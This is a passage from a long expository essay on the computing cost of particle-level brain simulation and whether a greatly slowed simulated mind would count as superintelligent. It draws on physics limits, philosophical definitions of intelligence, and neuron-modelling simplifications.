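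Perez and colleagues traced the speed of molecular dynamics simulations over 60 years. In 1964, a computer took 40 seconds to advance 250 atoms by one step. The top step rate then rose with processor clock speeds, until those levelled off at about 3 billion ticks per second in the mid-2000s. Since 2010, the top rate on ordinary hardware has stayed between 10,000 and 100,000 steps per second, and only for small groups of atoms. Anton 3 and the Cerebras chip exceeded this range with unusual designs. The Cerebras chip gives every atom its own core and passes a message between adjacent cores in a single clock tick.

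Large simulations on standard supercomputers are slower still. *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025), a study of a widely used molecular dynamics program, reports that the largest machines reached at most about 1,000 steps per second with two common force models, regardless of the number of atoms. With a model that lets chemical bonds form and break, as they do in a living brain, no machine exceeded 100 steps per second. At that rate, 10¹⁵ steps would take more than 300,000 years.

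Even at the best rate in the table, 1.144 million steps per second, one simulated second would take 28 years. So a machine with enough Cerebras chips for every atom in the brain, and perfect connections between them, would still run almost a billion times slower than real time. To reach real time, it would have to finish each step in a femtosecond, and light travels only 0.3 micrometres in that time. The cores on the Cerebras chip are about 0.23 millimetres apart, and light takes nearly 800 femtoseconds to travel that far. A real-time machine would therefore need processors hundreds of times closer together, even if they calculated instantly.

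For most researchers, these limits matter more than the number of atoms. *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025) notes that studies of biological molecules commonly simulate only tens to hundreds of thousands of atoms and need each step to take less time.

### Extrapolating from recent growth

Epoch AI, a company that tracks AI trends, found in February 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, ITPro reports. At that rate, computing power would grow tenfold about every two and a half years, and closing the gap between LineShine's benchmark speed and 10⁴³ FLOP/s, roughly 25 factors of ten, would take about 63 years. Starting from the best measured rate of atom-steps instead would add about ten years.

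This trend is a generous choice because AI chips get much of their speed from low-precision arithmetic, which is not always accurate enough for molecular dynamics. The total speed of the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers grew only 4.4% in the six months to November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. At that pace, gaining 25 factors of ten would take more than 650 years. TOP500 attributes the slow growth to AI companies buying up the available hardware, not to slowing technology, so the faster trend is probably the better guide to the near future.

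Adding chips could not sustain either trend for that long. Multiplying the 15.8 million GPUs by 10²⁵ would give 1.6 × 10³² GPUs, which at one kilogram each would have 80 times the mass of the Sun. Almost all the improvement would have to come from making each chip do more with the same material and energy.

### The heat from erasing information

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. Suppose that a memory cell contains either 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0. Two possible earlier states now lead to the same state of the cell. But the laws of physics never let two different states of an isolated system merge into one, so the difference must survive somewhere outside the cell. It ends up in the random motion of nearby atoms, which is heat. The smallest possible amount per erased bit is:

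heat = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the result is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Ordinary arithmetic erases information all the time. A computer that adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the answer, 8, has lost the difference between 3 + 5 and 2 + 6. Suppose, very optimistically, that each FLOP erases just one bit. A simulation at 10⁴³ FLOP/s would then give off at least:

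10⁴³ × 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules = 3 × 10²² watts

That is about 170,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, while the brain uses about 20 watts. To radiate that much heat at body temperature, the computer would need a surface more than 100,000 times as large as Earth's.

A colder computer would have a lower minimum power. At 3 kelvins, close to the temperature of deep space, the minimum would be about 3 × 10²⁰ watts, but cold objects radiate so weakly that the computer would need a surface about a million times larger to shed its heat.

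Existing machines are nowhere near Landauer's limit. LineShine draws 42.22 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware, or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per FLOP. That is more than six billion times the minimum for erasing one bit. At LineShine's efficiency, a real-time brain simulation would use as much power as 500,000 Suns produce. The extrapolation to 10⁴³ FLOP/s therefore holds only if engineers remove nearly all of this waste and also find more power than Earth receives from the Sun.

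### Two ways around the limit

Landauer's principle applies only to erasing information, and a computer doesn't have to erase anything. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run in reversible steps, each of which preserves enough information to undo it. The computer keeps its intermediate results, copies out the final answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to return the rest of its memory to its starting state.

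Molecular dynamics suits this method well. Rearranging the Verlet formula gives an atom's previous position from its current and next ones:

previous position = 2 × current position − next position + acceleration × (time step)²

If the program handles rounding without losing any digits, the simulation can run backwards from any point and doesn't need a stored history.

A reversible computer saves energy by running slowly. In the usual designs, halving the speed of an operation halves the heat it produces. More processors could make up some of the lost speed, but they wouldn't help with steps that must run in order. Correcting random errors also means erasing bits, which produces heat. Nobody has yet built a reversible computer close to the scale of a supercomputer, so although this approach avoids the argument from heat in principle, it gives no reason to expect a real-time simulation.

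The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a more fundamental limit that applies even to reversible computers. In quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how fast it can change from one distinguishable state to another, and each such change counts as at most one operation. Lloyd applied this to all the energy in matter, given by *E* = *mc*², and got a limit of about 10⁵⁰ operations per second per kilogram. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard, 2020) uses this figure to estimate how many minds an advanced civilisation could simulate.

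This limit allows a particle-level simulation of a brain. At 10⁵⁰ operations per second per kilogram, a tenth of a milligram of matter could perform the 10⁴³ operations per second needed. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard imagine a civilisation that can use a billionth of the theoretical maximum, which would still need only 100 kilograms.

But to reach Lloyd's limit, a computer would have to use all of its energy for computing, which would mean turning its matter into radiation and particles far hotter than the centre of the Sun. In a solid object such as a chip, almost all the energy is in the mass of its atoms, where it does no computing. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard accept that present civilisation is extremely far from the technology they imagine. The simulation is therefore physically possible under Lloyd's limit, but that is little evidence that anyone could build the computer for it.

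### What quantum computers would change

In a lecture in 1981, published the next year, Richard Feynman drew attention to the exponential cost of exact quantum simulations on digital computers, and suggested simulating quantum systems with machines that are themselves quantum. In 1996 Lloyd showed how a quantum computer could do this efficiently when each particle interacts directly with only a few others:

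1. It stores the state of the particles in a matching set of qubits.
2. It divides the time to be simulated into very short intervals.
3. In each interval, it applies the effect of each interaction separately, by an operation on the few qubits involved.
4. It repeats this for every interval. If the intervals are short enough, the error from treating the interactions separately stays small.

On a quantum computer, the number of operations grows roughly with the number of interactions times the number of time steps, rather than exponentially. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard point out that nobody has proved that quantum computers are more powerful than digital ones, although the evidence favours it. A quantum computer also might not be able to simulate all of physics efficiently, since gravity might not fit within quantum mechanics.

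A quantum computer would avoid the exponential growth, but it would still have to simulate the brain's 10²⁶ atoms through 10¹⁵ steps for each simulated second. It would need at least 10²⁶ qubits, and in practice many more, because current qubits are so error-prone that a design may use hundreds or thousands of them to make one reliable qubit. Quantum operations are also slow, and designers often assume that one round of error correction takes about a microsecond. Even if the computer could update the whole brain in a single round, simulating one second would take a billion seconds, or more than 30 years.

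Estimates for single molecules show how large the overhead is. A standard test case is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and other atoms that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a quantum computer with about four million physical qubits would need just under four days to find FeMoco's lowest energy. The calculation would include only the hundred or so electrons that matter most in the reaction, and would give one number, not a record of how the molecule moves. Researchers have since found ways to reduce such estimates, but a brain has about 5 × 10²⁶ electrons.

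### Atoms outpace electronics, but neurons do not

A particle-level simulation is slow on any foreseeable computer because the computer is also made of atoms and needs a great many of them to represent each simulated atom. The Cerebras chip contains roughly 2 × 10²⁴ silicon atoms, assuming it is as thick as a standard silicon wafer, and it simulated 8 × 10⁵ tantalum atoms. That is more than 2 × 10¹⁸ silicon atoms for each simulated atom. Most of the silicon only supports the circuits on its surface, so engineers could improve greatly on this ratio. But even a memory that stored one bit in every atom would need 248 atoms to represent a three-atom water molecule, at the 31 bytes per molecule that Sandberg and Bostrom allowed.

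Computers are also slower than the atoms they simulate. If a processor's clock ticks 3 billion times per second, each tick lasts about 330,000 femtoseconds, long enough for a hydrogen atom bonded to oxygen to vibrate some 33,000 times. The processor needs many ticks to calculate a small fraction of one vibration.

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard apply similar reasoning to simulated worlds that contain computers running simulations of their own. No computation is perfectly efficient, so each level must have less computing power than the one above it. They conclude that simulating an environment down to its most microscopic level would take an extremely large amount of computing power if its physics were like the outside world's.

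Neurons, unlike particles, are slow compared with a processor. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, and a processor's clock ticks about three million times in that time. A program that tracks neurons can therefore use millions of clock ticks on each firing and still keep up with real time. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and one Cerebras chip has more than 10¹² transistors. But a neuron does far more than a transistor, so these numbers don't show that a chip could replace a brain.

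## Would a mind that runs far too slowly still count as superintelligent?

A particle-level simulation of a brain on one of today's fastest computers would run about 10²⁵ times slower than the brain itself. Suppose the brain belonged to someone far more intelligent than any human who has ever lived. Whether the simulation would be superintelligent depends on whether speed is part of intelligence, which philosophers and computer scientists disagree about.

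### Definitions of superintelligence

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The definition doesn't mention speed, but speed mattered when he applied it. He denied that the scientific community is a superintelligence, partly because it does worse than a single brain in many fields. He noted, for example, that nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. By that standard, a mind that takes weeks to answer a question also falls short in at least one field.

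Chalmers called a system superintelligent if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He treated speed and intelligence as separate, so on his account slowing a system down doesn't make it less intelligent. He assumed this separation for simplicity and did not argue for it.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book, summarises:

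- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at tasks that they can divide among themselves.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

A very slow mind isn't a speed superintelligence. It also isn't a quality superintelligence if that term includes a minimum speed. *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo and Leo, defines one as a system that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

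In a mailing-list message titled *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain, or a dog's, would become superintelligent if it were sped up enough. Yudkowsky (1997), a writer on AI, replied that it would if intelligence meant raw computing power, but not if it meant what he called smartness. Sandberg (1997) distinguished qualitative intelligence, the ability to find good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given time. He argued that speeding up a mind would increase only the second, so an uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia. Finney (1997) argued that an average person would never come up with general relativity, however long they thought about it. In a later message, Bostrom (1998) called a sped-up human mind "weak" superintelligence and reserved "strong" for a mind that is also qualitatively better.

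If Sandberg was right, a slowed-down genius would produce fewer solutions in a century, but they would be just as good.

### Dennett's case for speed

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, a chapter of *The Intentional Stance*, wrote that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that cannot make sense of its changing surroundings quickly enough to look after itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex its brain. Dennett added that only relative speed matters. If everything important in the universe happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent being could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. The slowed being would be "worse than moronic" if it then moved to our universe.

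Dennett also imagined two machines running the same program, one of them a million times slower because it is made of beer cans and string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can steer a body through the world. Dennett thought this difference justified calling only the fast machine a mind. He compared ignoring speed to defending a missile shield on the grounds that the right control software could be written, even though it would run a thousand times too slowly to intercept a missile.

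But Dennett allowed that scientists whose program reproduced human thought far too slowly could still say they had discovered the essence of the mind, even though engineers would have no use for the program. He also thought it possible that no digital computer could ever run the right program fast enough. This might be so if neurons do much of their information processing with molecules, because a computer would then have to model those molecules. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him that a neuron could not exploit the speed of its molecules, because their effects spread through the cell too slowly. Dennett called this line of argument inconclusive at best.

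Chalmers could accept everything Dennett said about what the beer-can machine can't do. He would say that the machine is intelligent but useless, while Dennett would say that it isn't intelligent in practice, so they disagree mostly about how to use the word "intelligent". A definition like Bostrom's compares performance across practically every field, so the missing abilities count against the machine whether or not people call it intelligent.

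### A formal measure with no clock

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. An environment is anything computable that the agent can interact with, from a coin-guessing game to a simulated world, and it gives rewards that never total more than one. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so doing well in simple environments raises Υ(π) the most.

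The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter treat the agent as a function that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, and their formula doesn't include the time the agent needs to work out that action. In fact, the agent with the highest possible score, called AIXI, is uncomputable, so no digital computer could run it at any speed.

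Legg and Hutter deliberately left time out of their definition of intelligence. They quote researchers who included it. Ray Kurzweil, for example, defined intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter regard such limits as "either superfluous, or wrong". If every agent has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention the limits. If a new kind of computer removed them, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, people wouldn't consider it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

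The first half of this argument works only if slowness lowers an agent's score. In the formula it never does, because the environment always waits for the agent to act. To include speed, one could keep the formula but limit each turn to one second, and treat an agent that is still thinking when the turn ends as having done nothing. A highly intelligent but very slow agent would then do nothing for an enormous number of turns and score badly wherever inaction is penalized. The same program can therefore score very high or very low under the same formula, depending on what counts as a turn.

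*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) criticises a different part of the measure, its use of Occam's razor to give simple environments more weight. Changing the weights would not make the measure account for computing time.

Five years after the formula, Hutter (2012) was less sure about separating speed from intelligence, concluding in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between them. He pointed out that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. But many AI programs give better answers when they have more computation, so under a deadline a faster computer produces better decisions. Chess is one of his examples. A program could in theory play perfectly by searching every line to the end of the game, but no real computer can finish that search. With a fixed time per move, a program on a slower machine searches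 fewer positions and generally plays worse.

### One mind at three speeds

Suppose a mind would need five seconds to think of a reply in a conversation and ten years to solve a certain mathematics problem if it ran in real time. It also has one calendar month to complete a research project.

| Slowdown factor | Time to give one reply | Thinking done in one month | Time to solve the mathematical problem |
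|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 seconds | 3 days | 100 years |
| 10⁶ | 58 days | 2.6 seconds | 10 million years |
| 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ years | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds | 10²⁶ years |

With a slowdown factor of 10, talking to this mind would be like exchanging text messages with a busy friend. It couldn't drive a car, but it might still be the best researcher in the world. Suppose a project would take human scientists 50 years, but would take this mind only a month if it ran in real time. At a tenth of that speed it would need ten months, and it would still finish before the humans at any slowdown factor below 600.

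Slow thinking delays projects even less when they involve a lot of waiting. If a month of work consists of three days of thought and 27 days of waiting for experiments, thinking ten times slower stretches it to 57 days, not 300. Hutter made the related point that an agent that is slow compared with its environment receives more information per action, so its decisions may be better informed, though less carefully reasoned.

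With a slowdown factor of a million, the mind gets only 2.6 seconds of thought in its month. It would have to finish the 50-year project in under 26 minutes of its own time to beat the human scientists. With a factor of 10²⁵, the computer would complete only about one four-thousandth of the first time step in the month. The mind could not solve even the problem without a deadline, since astronomers expect the last ordinary stars to burn out within about 10¹⁴ years, and the computer would need power for a trillion times as long.

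The definitions give these verdicts on the same mind:

| Standard | Factor of 10 | Factor of 10⁶ | Factor of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers: speed is independent of intelligence | Superintelligent | Superintelligent | Superintelligent |
| Legg and Hutter: the environment waits | Same score as in real time | Same score | Same score |
| Bostrom (1998): much smarter than the best humans in practically every field | Borderline | No | No |
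| Pablo and Leo: qualitatively better and at least as fast as a human | No | No | No |
| Dennett: able to act in time | Depends on the task | No | No |

Pablo and Leo's definition is the strictest, but "as fast as" is ambiguous. The mind in the example thinks at a tenth of human speed and still finishes the research project decades before anyone else. If speed means the time taken to reach an answer, this mind meets the definition in research but not in conversation.

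Chalmers's definition is the broadest, but he cares about superintelligence because its outputs would transform the world. That reason doesn't apply to the slowest system, which would produce its first word long after the stars had burned out.

Ignoring speed also makes it very easy to "build" a superintelligence. Bostrom noted that any person of normal intelligence could act as a universal Turing machine, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. If a suitable program exists, that person could work through it by hand and write down everything a superintelligence would say. Whether anybody or anything would understand the answers is a separate question. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap allowed 10¹⁸ operations per simulated second for a model of the brain's neurons. If such a model were good enough, a person doing one operation every ten seconds would run it 10¹⁹ times slower than real time.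 That is a million times faster than the supercomputer's particle-level simulation, which has a slowdown factor of 10²⁵.

### A slow mind in an equally slow world

One might reply that a simulated mind would not notice its own slowness. Hutter considered a virtual world whose owners use extra computing power to speed up everything in it, including the inhabitants. The inhabitants could not tell, because their heartbeats and clocks would speed up too, and every event would still take the same number of beats or ticks. They would notice the change only if they could see the real world, where people would now appear "slower (but not dumber)". By the same reasoning, a mind slowed by a factor of 10²⁵, in a simulated city slowed by the same factor, could hold lively conversations and finish its projects on schedule by the city's clocks.

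This is a good argument that slowness does not damage the mind itself, and Dennett concedes the same point with his slowed-down universe. But it doesn't help people outside the simulation who want a vaccine before an epidemic spreads, because the virus still spreads at normal speed. With a slowdown factor of a million, one simulated minute would take almost two years. With a factor of 10²⁵, the whole history of the universe so far would fit into about 44 nanoseconds of the mind's time, far less than a neuron needs to fire. Simulating the city as well as the brain would also take more computation, so the mind would run even more slowly on the same computer.

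Mathematics is a partial exception, because a proof found in the simulation is also valid outside it and never goes out of date. People outside could use the proof if they could wait long enough for it, which might be reasonable with a slowdown of 10 times but is hopeless with one of 10²⁵.

### From a copied brain to a better one

So far the simulated brain has belonged to an imaginary genius, but no such brain exists to copy, and a copy of a real one would be only as intelligent as its owner. Chalmers therefore described brain emulation as "not obviously extendible", meaning that people may not be able to improve the method easily to get more intelligent systems. Most computer programs are extendible, and he expected the same of systems that learn. He gave biological reproduction as another example of a method that isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at it doesn't produce more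 intelligent children.

Chalmers suggested that people could still get beyond human intelligence by running emulated brains on faster hardware, running them in large clusters, or modifying them. They could also study the emulations to learn how thinking works and use that to build something better. A heavy slowdown rules out the speedup by definition and makes the other approaches nearly useless.

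A cluster of slow copies is useful only if each copy gets some thinking done. A million copies, each slowed by a factor of a million, would together do as much thinking per month as one ordinary person. But each copy would get only 2.6 seconds of thought, and a million people can't write a book in 2.6 seconds each. Most hard problems involve long chains of reasoning in which each thought depends on earlier ones, and extra copies don't shorten the chain. With a slowdown factor of 10²⁵, matching one person's total thinking time would take 10²⁵ supercomputers. Even among people, who think at full speed, Hutter saw no clear positive correlation between the number involved in a decision and the intelligence of the outcome.

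Someone who knew which changes would turn an average brain into a brilliant one could make them before starting the simulation, so modifying the brain would not require a fast simulation. But nobody knows this, and the obvious way to find out is to make a change, run the simulation and see how well it performs. If the simulation ran a million times slower than a real brain, a one-hour intelligence test would take 114 years. If it ran 10²⁵ times slower, no test would ever finish, and researchers would have no behaviour to study for clues about how thinking works. They could try out their changes on a simpler model that leaves out most of the physics, but if that model thought well enough to be worth testing, they would not need the particle-level one.

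## Which physical details of the brain could be left out?

A brain model that thinks at a useful speed must leave out almost all of the physics. It can do this and still preserve the mind only if there is scale separation between the brain's large, slow processes and its small, fast ones.

### Lasers, logic gates and turbulence

Sandberg and Bostrom give a laser as an example of scale separation. A vast number of atoms in the laser exchange energy with light, which forms patterns, called modes, that grow or fade. In many lasers the atoms adjust to the light much faster than the modes change, so the current strength of the light determines what the atoms are doing on average. A physicist can simulate such a laser by tracking only the strength of each mode.

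Computer logic is another example of a system whose physical details can be left out. A logic gate treats any voltage in a low range as 0 and any voltage in a high range as 1, and it outputs a clean 0 or 1 even if its input was slightly off. Small electrical disturbances therefore die out at each gate instead of building up, so a simulation of the computer can track only the bits and ignore the currents.

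Turbulent fluids lack scale separation because their eddies range from large to small with no gap in between. Engineers can still simulate these fluids without tracking particles, because even the smallest eddies are usually far larger than molecules and the fluid can be treated as continuous. If the brain resembled a turbulent fluid, a model of it might need much finer detail than individual neurons but still not need atoms.

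### From atoms to concentrations

The least controversial simplification is to track concentrations instead of the position, speed and orientation of every molecule. Such a model stores, for example, the number of calcium ions per litre in each small compartment of a cell. It calculates reactions with the law of mass action, under which two substances react at a rate proportional to the product of their concentrations.

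This works partly because molecules in water collide so often that each one loses all trace of its earlier direction within about a trillionth of a second, a billion times faster than a neuron fires. Random differences also tend to cancel out in large numbers. If a compartment contains *N* molecules of a substance on average, the number typically varies by about √*N*. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated that about a million sodium ions enter a typical axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output, each time it fires. If they crossed independently, that number would vary by only about 0.1%.

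Averaging works badly when there are few molecules. Neurons receive many of their inputs on tiny bulges called dendritic spines, which can be as small as a tenth of a cubic micrometre. At the usual resting concentration, a spine of that size contains about six free calcium ions, and the number typically varies by 40%. Sandberg and Bostrom note that some genes also depend on so few molecules that a single random reaction can affect whether the gene switches on. A model can handle these cases without simulating individual atoms, by storing a count of the molecules and drawing random numbers to decide when the next reaction happens.

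### From ion channels to currents

A neuron's membrane contains thousands of ion channels, proteins that open and close to let particular ions through. Each has tens of thousands of atoms. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the combined effect of these channels in one patch of membrane with four variables:

C × dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the voltage across the membrane, and dV/dt is how fast it changes. C is the membrane's capacitance, the charge needed to change its voltage by one volt, and I is the current from an electrode or neighbouring membrane. The other three terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak current. Each equals a conductance (how easily the ions get through) times the difference between V and E, the voltage at which that current would stop.

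The conductances g_Na and g_K are the values with every channel open. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and determine what fraction of the channels is open at a given moment. They all follow the same kind of rule, which for n is:

dn/dt = α(V) × (1 − n) − β(V) × n

One can picture a potassium channel as having four gates that open and close independently, each open with probability n. Closed gates open at rate α and open gates close at rate β, and both rates depend on voltage. The channel conducts only if all four gates are open, so if n is 0.5, about 6% of the channels (0.5⁴) conduct.

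Together the equations produce the pulse, or spike, that a neuron sends. At rest the inside of the cell is at about −70 millivolts. If the voltage rises far enough, m increases quickly and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further and opens more sodium channels, until the voltage reaches about +30 millivolts. Within about a millisecond, h falls and closes the sodium channels, while n rises and lets potassium out, restoring the resting voltage.

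Hodgkin and Huxley chose α and β to fit their recordings from a giant nerve fibre of the squid. They then used the equations to calculate the speed at which a spike travels along the fibre, which they had not fitted. They got 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. The equations left out the molecular detail, which was still unknown because nobody had yet observed an individual ion channel.

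Later recordings showed that single channels open and shut at random, so the smooth conductances in the equation are averages. If each channel has an even chance of being open, the open fraction typically varies by 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 channels and by 5 percentage points with 100. Aldo Faisal and colleagues calculated in 2005 that in axons thinner than about a tenth of a micrometre, channels opening by chance would set off so many false spikes that the axon would be useless. A model of very thin axons may therefore need to include this randomness, but it doesn't need to simulate the channels' atoms.

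A model can also have many wrong values and still behave correctly. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives rhythmic movements in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. The versions differed in their channels and connection strengths. Only about 2% of them produced a rhythm like the real one, so the values can't be arbitrary, but some of those versions had very different values from one another.

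### From currents to pulses

A neuron's spikes are all nearly the same size, and the axon regenerates each one as it travels, much as a logic gate restores a weakened signal to a clear 0 or 1. A spiking network therefore records when each neuron fires and leaves out the spike's shape, the ion channels and often the cell's branches.

This simplification is riskier than the others. The branches of a neuron can process their inputs separately before the cell combines them, and at some synapses the voltage before a spike affects how much neurotransmitter the spike releases. John Fiala, a participant in the workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, thought that an emulation needs at least a spiking network to capture what is specific to one person's brain. He thought it would probably need to model the brain at least down to the concentrations of small molecules to capture everything that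 ion channels, changes in proteins and randomness at synapses contribute to computation.

A still coarser model replaces groups of neurons with their average activity. Sandberg and Bostrom thought scale separation was less likely at this level.

### Details smaller than the noise

Brains work at about 310 kelvins, where heat keeps every molecule in random motion. Many synapses often release no neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. If thinking carries on while heat randomly changes some detail from moment to moment, then thinking cannot depend on the exact value of that detail.

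Sandberg and Bostrom use this argument to answer the objection that brains are analogue, with quantities that vary continuously, while computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values. Spread over a range of 100 millivolts, these are about 1.5 microvolts apart. Recordings of the brain's electric fields have background noise of tens of microvolts, so the rounding errors would be smaller than the noise, and a programmer could add more bits for greater precision.

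A model may still need to include noise. In stochastic resonance, noise helps a sense organ detect a signal that is too weak to trigger it alone, because random fluctuations push the signal's peaks over the threshold. A model can reproduce this effect with random numbers of the right size and frequency. It doesn't need to calculate the collisions that cause the noise in a real brain, unless the noise contains a hidden pattern that matters. Sandberg and Bostrom report no evidence of such a pattern.

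Small errors are also harmless only if they are random. Suppose a synapse releases neurotransmitter half of the time, but a model sets the chance at 50.5%. Nobody could detect the difference from a single release. Over a million releases, however, the average varies by chance by only about 0.05 percentage points, a tenth of the error. If every synapse in the model had the same error, it might change the activity of a whole brain region, much as a drug can. The error in a model's averages therefore has to be far smaller than the noise in any one event.

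Small events can affect behaviour too. Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht trained rats to respond when they felt electrical stimulation in the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. When the researchers stimulated just one neuron there, the rats responded slightly more often than without stimulation. Sandberg and Bostrom cite this experiment as evidence that very small disturbances can grow into differences in behaviour. The result is a good reason not to average over groups of neurons. It gives little reason to model molecules, though, because making a neuron fire even once moves a huge number of ions.

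### Why chaos does not rule out a model

Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that the brain is chaotic. If it is, small errors in a model of it grow exponentially. Suppose, for illustration, that errors double every 10 milliseconds. An error that starts at a trillionth of the size that matters would reach that size after 40 doublings, or 0.4 seconds. Measuring the brain a billion times more precisely would add only 0.3 seconds to the forecast.

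No level of physical detail would let a simulation predict exactly what a particular brain will do. Even an atom-for-atom copy of the brain would soon behave differently from the original, because heat would jostle its molecules differently. Exact prediction is therefore too strict a standard for judging a simulation.

A more sensible standard is whether the model does what the brain might have done. Weather forecasters cannot say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but a good climate model can give the right number of rainy days. Similarly, a brain model could choose a different word than the original brain would in a particular conversation and still have the same vocabulary, memories and sense of humour. Chaos is a reason to accept errors in the model's starting state, but not errors in its rules. A climate model with the wrong physics gets the climate wrong,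 and a brain model with the wrong balance of excitation and inhibition might produce seizures instead of normal activity.

### Slow chemistry, glia and energy

Brains use chemical signals as well as spikes. Sandberg and Bostrom counted about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, substances that change how neurons respond, and they expected researchers to find more. Because neuromodulators affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness, they considered it "probably crucial" to model all of these interactions. A spiking network without neuromodulators could be unable to fall asleep or pay attention, even if all its connections were correct.

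Their roadmap includes informal ratings, from 2008, of how likely an emulation is to need various mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Speed or range | Likely to be needed? | What a model would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term changes in synapses | Tens of milliseconds upwards | Very likely | Usually 1–3 more variables per synapse |
| Undiscovered transmitters and neuromodulators | Varies | Very likely | More of the same kinds of variable |
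| Chemicals that spread between cells | About 20 micrometres for dopamine, up to 0.2 millimetres for nitric oxide | Somewhat likely | A model of diffusion |
| New neurons and changes in cell shape | Hours to months | Somewhat likely | A model of growth |
| Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells | Seconds or more | Possible | At least ten times more storage, but slower updates |
| Electric fields between neighbouring neurons | Mostly local | Possible | About 10 terabytes of memory |

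All of these can be added to a model of cells or compartments without tracking individual atoms. Ten terabytes is tiny compared with the 310 trillion terabytes needed to record every molecule.

Later evidence makes a stronger case for including glia. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a review of how anaesthetics work, describes experiments in which researchers activated astrocytes, a type of glial cell, in a region of the brainstem. The animals were more wakeful, less sensitive to the anaesthetic isoflurane and quicker to wake from it. The review also links energy supply to signalling. In slices of mouse brain, isoflurane blocked part of the machinery that produces ATP, the cell's fuel, which disrupted the recycling of the packets in which synapses store neurotransmitter.

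Two philosophers have based more general objections on metabolism and energy. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that minds depend on the way living cells work, with molecules that constantly build, break down and jostle one another in water. A computer that runs a brain model has nothing like this activity, even if its outputs are the same. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), which classifies 14 objections to conscious digital machines, calls his view fine-grained functionalism. Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that minds depend on what they are made of, because all real information processing takes energy and different materials need different amounts.

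Godfrey-Smith's argument mainly concerns whether a machine could have experiences. Someone could accept it and still expect a brain model without any metabolism to prove theorems. Thagard's point is relevant to abilities, since a system that cannot get enough energy cannot think fast enough to be useful. But it limits the choice of hardware and doesn't show that a program must simulate ATP. The isoflurane experiments are better evidence for including some metabolism. If a shortage of fuel changes what a synapse does, the model needs a variable for fuel, though it may not need to include the molecules that produce the fuel.

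### Quantum computation in microtubules

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff propose that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, hollow tubes of the protein tubulin that help cells keep their shape. In their theory, Orch OR (orchestrated objective reduction), many tubulin molecules enter a joint superposition, in which each has two shapes at once. They propose that the superposition collapses by itself and that each collapse is a moment of experience. The collapse happens after a time *t* = ħ/*E*, where ħ is a constant of quantum physics and *E* is the gravitational energy associated with the separation of the two shapes.

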